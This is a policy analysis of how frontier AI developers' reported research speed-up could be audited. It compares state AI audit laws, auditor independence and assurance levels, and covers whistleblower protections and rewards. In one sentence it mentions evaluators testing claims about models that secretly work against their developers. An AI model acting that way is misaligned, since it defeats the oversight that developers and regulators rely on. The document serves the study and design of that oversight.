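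The amount by which AI speeds up a developer's research is harder to audit than a gas bill because it is an estimate. American auditing standards allow three ways of testing an estimate in company accounts. The auditor can examine how the company produced it, make her own estimate, or check it against later events. If a bank predicts that 2% of its loans will go unpaid, the following year's repayments will show how good the prediction was. No later event will show how fast a developer's research would have gone without AI, so an auditor has only the first two methods.

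### Auditing accounts and emissions

Rules for company accounts and emissions are much more detailed than the Illinois rules for AI audits.

| | US listed companies' accounts | EU emissions market | California emissions reports | Illinois AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Not specified |
| Materiality | Auditor's judgement, often about 5% of pre-tax profit | 5% of emissions, or 2% above 500,000 tonnes | 5% of emissions | Not defined |
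| Who approves the auditor | The auditors' regulator, by registration | A national accreditation body | The state's Air Resources Board | Nobody |
| Rotation | Lead partner, after five years | Lead auditor, after several years | Whole firm, after six years | None |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The auditors' regulator | The accreditation body, every year | The Air Resources Board, which can overrule a verifier | Nobody |

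In all four, the audited company chooses the auditor and pays the bill.

Registration and inspection do not guarantee good audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created for auditors, inspects a selection of audits each year. It reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on at least one point. For the four largest firms, the rate was 20%, down from 26%.

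These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because the PCAOB deliberately picks riskier audits to inspect, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But these firms have settled standards, large staffs and a regulator that can fine them, and AI auditors have none of these yet.

If an installation in the EU emissions market doesn't submit a verified report, the regulator makes its own conservative estimate, one unlikely to be too low. A plant therefore gains little by keeping its records from the verifier. A state AI regulator could similarly assume that an unverified speed-up is near the top of the plausible range. A developer with a low speed-up would then want an audit to prove it. None of the three state AI laws gives a regulator this power.

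California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, also shows how to introduce assurance gradually. It requires limited assurance of a company's own emissions at first, then reasonable assurance from 2030, when verifiers will have had several years of practice.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to organise and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could expect the plant to hire somebody else next time.

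Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a random selection of plants. Their sample had 473 plants, of which about half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, they changed several things at once over two years:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
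- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Other technical staff repeated a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a kind of air pollution, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

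Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully for the plants they were assigned than for the plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. Accurate reports apparently made those plants expect the regulator to act against them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

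Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It does suggest that banning payment by results isn't enough, since a client can reward a lenient auditor by hiring him again. But auditors' work was easier to check in the experiment than it would be for an AI regulator. A second technician could put a probe in the same chimney and get nearly the right answer, whereas a second auditor of a research speed-up might repeat the first one's mistake. Re-checks would work much better for usage logs and computing records than for the final estimate of the speed-up.

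### What the Illinois audit covers

Only Illinois requires a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit covers section 10 of the Act, which includes the framework, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements.

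The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor fairly broad access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from section 10, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the method, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that makes a false statement.

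It is less clear whether the audit tests the accuracy of figures. Suppose the auditor of a developer's summaries finds one of the following:

- The developer missed a quarterly summary. This is plainly a deviation that the auditor must report.
- A summary uses a speed-up of 1.3 to argue that the risk is low, and a memo to the chief executive gives 3. The summary may break the ban on misleading statements, so the auditor has to consider whether the figure was accurate, or at least honest and reasonable.
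- The summary doesn't mention the speed-up at all. The auditor probably has nothing to report, because the law doesn't require the figure.

So the audit covers accuracy only through the ban, and only for statements about catastrophic risk. Even then, the auditor has to conclude only whether the developer "substantially complied" with the whole section, and doesn't have to give an opinion on any particular number. An auditor who wanted to do as little work as possible could confirm that the company has a procedure for reviewing its summaries without recalculating anything in them.

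The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written such standards for catastrophic AI risk. Illinois could fill much of this gap with guidance that asks auditors to trace every figure in an internal-use summary back to its source. An auditor can hardly judge whether a summary was misleading without doing this, though developers might object that it goes beyond the Act.

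### California's two laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider the organizations' methods, staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and set procedures for suspending those that misrepresent facts in audit reports. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire a designated organization.

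The law also gives developers little reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have presumed, in personal injury and property damage suits, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. In the final version, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The change is sensible because a presumption would have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier.

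AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit of the controls behind an internal-use summary would probably count, because SB 53 requires the summary, but an audit of a speed-up figure that a developer publishes voluntarily might not.

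Registered auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during an audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role in the audited work as the client's employee. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must disclose any material gaps in their access. Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own professional standards. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General.

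These rules on gaps and records are better than anything in the Illinois Act. However, California regulates AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to be audited. Illinois does require these audits, without approving or inspecting the auditors. A state that combined California's rules for auditors with Illinois's audit requirement would have most of a functioning system.

### Four levels of AI audit

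In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can use | What may escape her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outside access to a model, some documents, company statements | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
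| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, record or employee, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

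Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

AAL-1 would be nearly useless for checking a reported research speed-up. The auditor examines a particular model for a few weeks and accepts most of what the company tells her without checking it, as a regulator already does with an internal-use summary. AAL-2 is the lowest level that gives the auditor computing records and logs. Brundage and colleagues expect it to expose negligence and the cherry-picking of favourable test results, and cherry-picking is probably the easiest way to understate a speed-up. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving her. If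 the planning team's higher estimate existed only in a private chat group, she might never find it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which was similar to AAL-2 in length and access, is the closest thing so far to an audit of a speed-up. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had also done several reviews of Anthropic's published risk reports over the previous year.

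METR's work across the industry has been less intensive. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, includes statements from OpenAI and Google about their internal use of AI, which Chan and colleagues quote. Google, for example, said that staff used AI in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task". An auditor could check that statement but would struggle to find it false because it's so general.

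In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Testing a finished model just before release can't replace this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Research acceleration also happens at that stage.

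Anthropic and OpenAI have made uneven progress. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

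Embedding evaluators in a company could produce useful information without producing assurance in the accountant's sense. An evaluator who looks for problems in general has no agreed criteria and may never give an opinion on a particular statement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closer to assurance, because it proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research designed this for claims about models that secretly work against their developers, but evaluators could also try to falsify a claim such as "our research went 1.8 times as fast".

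These arrangements remain voluntary, and a company could end them after an unwelcome finding. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring embedded auditors at certain companies. Their models are nuclear and banking regulators, which have long placed their own inspectors inside the companies they supervise.

### An audit of one speed-up figure

Suppose a developer reports that AI made its research 1.8 times as fast from July to September, when it had 400 research projects. A state asks an auditor with roughly AAL-2 access to examine the figure.

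She first needs criteria, which the developer should have filed before July. Suppose they define the speed-up as the working time the quarter's projects would have taken without AI, divided by the time they actually took. The filing also lists which activities count as research and which models the figure covers.

**Secured logs.** Each day during the quarter, the developer sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of its usage logs, a short code calculated from the whole file. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but even a small change to the file would produce a different code. When the auditor opens the logs in October, she can recalculate the codes to check whether anyone edited the files after the developer sent the codes. The codes can't show whether the logs were complete to begin with.

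The auditor herself draws a random sample of 60 of the 400 projects after the quarter has ended, so that the developer can't prepare them. If the developer had left AI use out of the records for 20 projects, she would have about a 96% chance of drawing at least one of them. She estimates the speed-up for each sampled project and averages the results, giving more weight to projects that took more time. If the projects' speed-ups have a standard deviation of 0.9, the average has a sampling error of about ±0.2 at 95% confidence.

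To check that the measurement is repeatable, two teams of raters estimate the same projects without seeing each other's results or the developer's figure. If their estimates typically differ by 0.5, the method is too subjective to support a strong conclusion. The auditor also runs a small randomized trial of the current internal model with some of the developer's researchers. The trial can reveal an error that both teams share, such as trusting what staff say about their own speed.

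The auditor chooses which staff to interview and meets them without their managers. She asks which models they used, what the logs might miss and whether they know of a higher estimate. This works only if employees aren't afraid to answer. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an audit agreement should state in writing that staff may speak freely to the auditor.

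**Comparison with computing use.** AI systems need computing power to do research, so the auditor can check the usage logs against records of computing use. Suppose the logs account for 6 million processor-hours of work by AI research agents, but the data centre's billing records show 9 million. Then a third of the agents' work is missing from the logs, and the speed-up calculated from them is probably too low. Bills from an outside cloud provider would be especially good evidence, because the developer doesn't write them.

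The auditor should then give separate conclusions on the records and on the estimate. If her average is 2.1, she can't honestly say that 1.8 is false, because the sampling error alone almost covers the gap and the raters' judgement adds more uncertainty. She might write:

> In our opinion, the usage logs cover all models used for research in the period, and the developer applied its filed method correctly. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the speed-up is below 1.6 or above 2.5. Our own estimate is 2.1.

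The first sentence gives reasonable assurance on facts. The second gives limited assurance on a range, which is about as much as anyone could currently defend. The third gives the regulator a number the developer didn't choose.

Auditors have used parts of this design elsewhere, but nobody appears to have published an audit that combines them.

| Step | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Secured logs | Common in computer security; untested as evidence for a speed-up |
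| Random sample of projects | Routine in financial audits; no published outside audit of an AI developer's research projects |
| Two independent teams of raters | Common in social science; untested on AI research projects |
| Randomized trial | METR has run trials with publicly available AI tools; none published by an outside auditor on a developer's unreleased models |
| Staff interviews | METR used them at Anthropic |
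| Comparison with computing use | METR examined training compute at Anthropic; untested as a check on whether usage logs are complete |

The raters are the weakest part of the design, since the final number depends on their judgement of how long a project would have taken without AI. A one-year trial at one or two developers would be sensible before attaching penalties to the estimate. The checks on logs and computing records could carry penalties sooner, because they deal with ordinary facts.

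### Scarcity, fees, secrets and liability

Very few people can do this work. CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's embedded team that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and that something would go unreviewed.

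Krell is right about auditing a whole company, but six people could audit one figure if somebody else defined it and the developer kept good records. Because there are so few large developers to audit, the shortage of experts is harder to solve than the cost. Regulators could reduce the work by requiring one full audit a year and lighter checks of the records in the other quarters. California does something similar for emissions, requiring a full verification at least every three years. Accounting firms could also handle the logs and sampling and subcontract the rest to AI specialists.

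Payment is a more serious problem, given what happened in Gujarat. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The Illinois Act bars a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but doesn't specify whether a business partnership counts.

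Nonprofits that fund their own audits avoid some of this pressure, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with this arrangement. But a nonprofit may still need the developer's goodwill to get access next year, and its reputation depends on that access. It would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and pay from a common fund. New York's legislature could add audit fees to what large developers already pay towards the state's office. With only four or five qualified auditors, the regulator would have few to choose from at random, especially after excluding those with conflicts of interest. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor who found too many problems.

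Developers also worry about trade secrets, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. The Illinois General Assembly lets developers require auditors to read documents on the premises, and lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes can't show an inspector what she relied on. If she also works in California, she might be unable to comply with its ten-year retention rule. A locked archive at the developer's office, which only the auditor and regulator could open, would protect the secrets and preserve the evidence.

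The state also needs to see more than the public does. The Illinois Act entitles the agency and the Attorney General only to the redacted report. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version but sending the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That seems clearly better, because regulators are the readers most likely to need the redacted parts.

The penalties in the Illinois Act apply to developers, not careless auditors. By contrast, shareholders can sue a company's financial auditor, and the PCAOB can fine it or ban it from the profession. Liability alone doesn't ensure independence, as the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, showed. Government approval doesn't ensure it either, since Boeing's own employees certified parts of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. But without any liability, an auditor who signs whatever the developer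 gives her risks only her reputation.

Full liability for wrong estimates would probably worsen the shortage of auditors, because a small nonprofit could not survive one large judgment. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw accreditation. For example, the law could protect an auditor whose speed-up estimate of 2.1 turns out to be wrong, but not one who claims to have checked 60 projects after checking only ten.

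## Whistleblower protection, rewards and private fraud suits

An auditor can ask only for records she knows or suspects exist. If a developer reports a research speed-up of 1.3 to the state while its planning team shares an estimate of 2.5 only in a private chat group, the group's members may be the only people who can show that the report contradicts the company's own evidence.

The group may not realise this, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to show staff its internal-use summary. The analyst who arrived at 2.5 might never learn what the company told Cal OES. A simple remedy would be to require developers to show the reported figure and the method to everyone who supplied an estimate.

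Employees who notice a contradiction have a lot to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. The state bans on false statements have partly solved this problem, because a misleading report about catastrophic risk is now itself illegal.

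### Protection in California, Illinois and New York

SB 53 added a section to California's Labor Code, available on FindLaw, that forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" for certain reports. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people that includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court could include anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

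A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe her report is true, but it can turn out to be wrong. Understating a speed-up would rarely meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk on its own, so she would do better to report it as a false statement.

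Employees who aren't covered can still report violations under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. An analyst on the planning team could tell the Attorney General that the summary was misleading. If the company had reported the speed-up without linking it to catastrophic risk, the summary might not have broken the law, but section 1102.5 would still protect her if she reasonably believed that it had. Oddly, SB 53 doesn't list Cal OES as a recipient of whistleblower reports, even though Cal OES receives the summaries. The Institute points out that employees can report violations to Cal OES under the general law.

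If the developer fires a whistleblower, she can sue. She has to show that her report contributed to the decision, and the developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Employers nearly always have another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

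A California court can also issue a temporary order against the developer while the case continues, and it must consider whether retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit is the main deterrent.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report. But the Institute warns that companies can probably work out who wrote a report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. Anonymity offers little protection if only 12 people have seen the 2.5 estimate.

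Illinois copied most of these rules but added the agency that receives the summaries to the list of recipients. It also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. The general act is broader than the new AI provisions because it already covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Employees who want to sue will also depend on it, because the AI law creates no private right to sue and doesn't fine retaliation.

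New York's amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. The original protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, but the amendments removed the entire section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, including New York's general labour law, which is stronger than California's. It protects contractors as well as employees, and covers dangers to public health or safety even when they break no law. New York staff have therefore lost less protection than the deletion suggests, though large developers there don't have to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

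Contractors are worse off in California, where a late amendment to SB 53 removed them from its protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the law leaves some of the best-informed people unprotected. Connecticut has also followed California's model, banning retaliation since October 1, 2026 and requiring anonymous reporting channels by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

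### The federal bill and the European channel

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover contractors and former staff across the country. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but that it was still pending on November 5, 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

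The U.S. Senate bill would protect, but not reward, people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor. An employee who proved retaliation would get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. But a false report to California breaks state law, not federal law, so an analyst who revealed one would have to argue that it concealed a substantial danger.

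In November 2025, the European Commission opened an encrypted channel for reporting breaches of the EU AI Act to its AI Office. People who work with providers of general-purpose models can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive follow-up questions. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. A researcher in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce the directive against an American employer.

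The channel could be especially useful for the speed-up. The Commission can fine a provider that gives it incomplete information, but it has to know what to ask for. If an employee told the AI Office that a 2.5 estimate existed, the Office could request that document by name.

| | People protected | What they can report | If the employer retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees | Violations; for covered employees, also catastrophic dangers | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, legal fees |
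| Illinois | Employees | Violations; substantial dangers | Lawsuit under the general Whistleblower Act |
| New York | Employees and contractors, under general labour law | Violations; substantial dangers | Lawsuit under general labour law |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; dangers the company fails to address | Job back, double back pay, costs |
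| EU | Employees, contractors, former staff, some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | Remedies under national law |

### How the SEC pays informants

These laws at best restore what an informant has lost. The SEC can make her rich. Congress created its award programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. Suppose a developer tells investors that AI has made its research three times as fast, although its own evidence supports only 1.3, and an engineer decides to report it:

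1. She submits original information from her own knowledge or analysis, before the SEC asks her for it. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits it for her.
2. The SEC investigates, which can take years. If the case ends in penalties and repayments of more than $1 million, it posts a notice, and she has 90 days to claim an award.
3. SEC staff assess how much her information contributed to the case. The SEC then awards her between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. It can raise the percentage if she also reported internally, and reduce it if she took part in the fraud or waited unreasonably long.
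4. If the SEC turns her down, she can appeal to a federal court. She can't appeal over the percentage if it falls within the permitted range.

Awards come from a fund financed by penalties, so they don't reduce what harmed investors receive. Directors, compliance staff and auditors who learn of a fraud through their work generally can't claim awards, with exceptions such as when they have told the company and waited 120 days. A similar rule for AI could exclude the people who prepare internal-use summaries.

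The SEC awarded nearly $600 million to 68 whistleblowers in the year to September 2023, including a record $279 million to one person. The following year it awarded about $255 million to 47 people, bringing the total since the programme began to more than $2.2 billion.

SEC rules also forbid companies, whether or not they are listed, from obstructing reports to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had done this.

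The programme does not reward an engineer for exposing an understatement to the state. Suppose a developer reported a figure of 3 to investors and 1.3 to California. An engineer could earn an award by showing that 1.3 was right, because investors would have been misled. If she showed instead that the report to California was false and 3 was right, nobody would pay her for it.

### Suing on the government's behalf

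Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can bring a fraud suit, called a qui tam suit, for the government and keep part of the proceeds. Suppose a company bills a federal agency for $10 million of work it never did, and an employee finds out. She files a complaint under seal, so neither the company nor the public can see it, and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The department has 60 days to investigate, but courts routinely extend this period, often for years. The department can then take over the case or let her pursue it alone.

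A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, here $30 million, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. If the government takes over the case, the employee normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million before any share of the penalties. If she wins without the government, she receives 25% to 30%, or up to $9 million. The company also pays her legal costs.

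However, the Act protects federal money, and a developer doesn't request any by submitting an internal-use summary. The Act also covers companies that lie to avoid paying what they owe the government, so an informant might argue that a developer lied to avoid a fine. Courts have rejected similar arguments. In *United States ex rel. Simoneaux v. E.I. duPont de Nemours* (2016), an employee alleged that the chemicals company DuPont had avoided penalties by failing to report dangerous leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. A federal appeals court ruled that a penalty that has not been imposed is not a debt under the Act. Fines under SB 53 would also go to a state. California, New York and Illinois have their own false claims acts, but those protect state and local money in much the same way.

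A federal contract could change this. If the Pentagon paid a developer on condition that it accurately reported how much of its research was automated, a knowingly false report could make each invoice a false claim. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the broken condition must matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials learned the true figure and kept paying, the developer would have a good defence. An informant might also struggle to show that the government lost money if the model worked as promised, although the developer would still face penalties for each false claim.

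Whistleblowers have already brought such cases over security promises. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in federal contracts. The company settled for $9 million in 2022, and Markus received $2.61 million.

A Senate bill, S. 5601, could create more conditions of this kind for AI companies. It would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report their security measures when they bid and recertify the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that used a model from such a company. A supplier that lied about who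 could access its models might face a qui tam suit. The reports would not cover research speed-up unless Congress or the Pentagon added it.

Qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, accused several healthcare companies of exaggerating patients' illnesses to obtain higher federal payments. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed her suit, holding that someone who sues on behalf of the United States exercises the power of a federal officer, and that Zafirov had not been appointed in the way the Constitution requires. Zafirov and the Justice Department appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit heard the case in December 2025.

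The dismissal doesn't bind other judges, and four federal appeals courts had earlier upheld qui tam suits. But three Supreme Court justices expressed interest in the question in 2023, so the Court may well have to settle it. Awards like the SEC's avoid the problem because the agency brings the case itself.

### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the company did not reveal itself, employees revealed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also revealed a large share.

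Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and qui tam suits are common, but only 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't an experiment, and a nurse may find a false bill easier to spot than an engineer would find a doubtful estimate. The study also shows why employees stay silent. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became known, they lost their job, left under pressure or had to accept significantly different duties.

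Later work supports both findings. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared federal court circuits that differed in how favourably their rulings treated informants. Better prospects of a reward led to more qui tam suits. The government also joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the rewards did not mostly attract worthless cases. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers reported more safety problems when their state raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly.

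Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, which gives them another reason to keep quiet. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts. Among those companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. At an AI company, exposing an understatement might delay the next model or bring stricter supervision, and employees with shares would bear part of the cost.

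### What a bounty could pay

California could copy the SEC and give informants a share of its AI fines. An award of 10% to 30% of the maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000. A lawyer who charged a third would take up to $100,000 of that, and tax would reduce it further. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, an informant would get nothing from a single fine, even the maximum, because the SEC pays only when sanctions total more than $1 million.

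A researcher would compare the award with what she might lose. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that reporting will cost her $2 million in pay and shares, about what Kokotajlo risked, her expected loss is $600,000. If there is a 20% chance that her report leads to a fine, a $300,000 award is worth $60,000 to her on average. Even 30% of the $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations in New York and Illinois would be worth only $180,000. The fine would have to be more than $10 million for a 30% share to cover her expected loss.

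A whistleblower award set as a share of a turnover-based fine could easily be too large. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, even 10% of the maximum EU fine would be $150 million. Few people need that much to report a memo, so awards would need a maximum as well as a minimum.

It would be better to separate the award from the fine. A state could pay a fixed sum when an informant's evidence reveals a relevant estimate that the company should have disclosed, whether or not a court later imposes a penalty. If that raised her chance of payment from 20% to 50%, an award of $1.2 million would cover the $600,000 expected loss. If stronger protection also halved her risk of losing the $2 million, an award of $600,000 would be enough. Developers could finance the awards through fees like those New York will charge them once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Split among six companies,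 a $1.2 million award would cost each $200,000.

This arrangement would require developers to disclose their other estimates, which no state does yet. Otherwise officials would have to decide whether 1.3 was false before they could pay anyone. The legislature would also have to fund the payments. In Illinois, for example, AI fines will go into one of the Attorney General's funds, and the AI law sets nothing aside for informants.

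### False tips, leaked secrets and bypassed managers

Rewards attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 from two people. A state that supervises six developers would receive far fewer, and asking tipsters for a specific document would make false tips easier to dismiss. But an honest employee can misread an early draft or an optimistic planning scenario. The state should therefore respond to a tip by requesting records, and give the company a chance to explain them before accusing it of anything.

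A more serious danger is that someone seeking a reward will copy far more than the report requires, perhaps including research secrets that would help a rival. Federal law already protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who give them to the press. A state could reduce the risk further by paying whistleblowers to identify a document instead of copying it. The whistleblower would give the document's name, date and recipients, and the regulator would request it from the company. This would better protect secrets, but the company might destroy the document first unless the law required it to keep such records.

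Companies also worry that rewards will tempt employees to skip internal channels, where managers could fix a mistake within days. This would be a loss. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose staff used internal hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. But the SEC's programme doesn't seem to have had this effect on a large scale. The agency has reported that around four in five of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. That figure leaves out insiders whose tips didn't lead to an award, so it may not be typical.

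The SEC also encourages employees to report inside the company first. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if she had made it on the day she reported internally. An AI bounty could copy this rule, but it shouldn't make internal reporting compulsory. If an analyst is one of only 12 people with access to an estimate, reporting its omission internally would effectively identify her to the managers who left it out.

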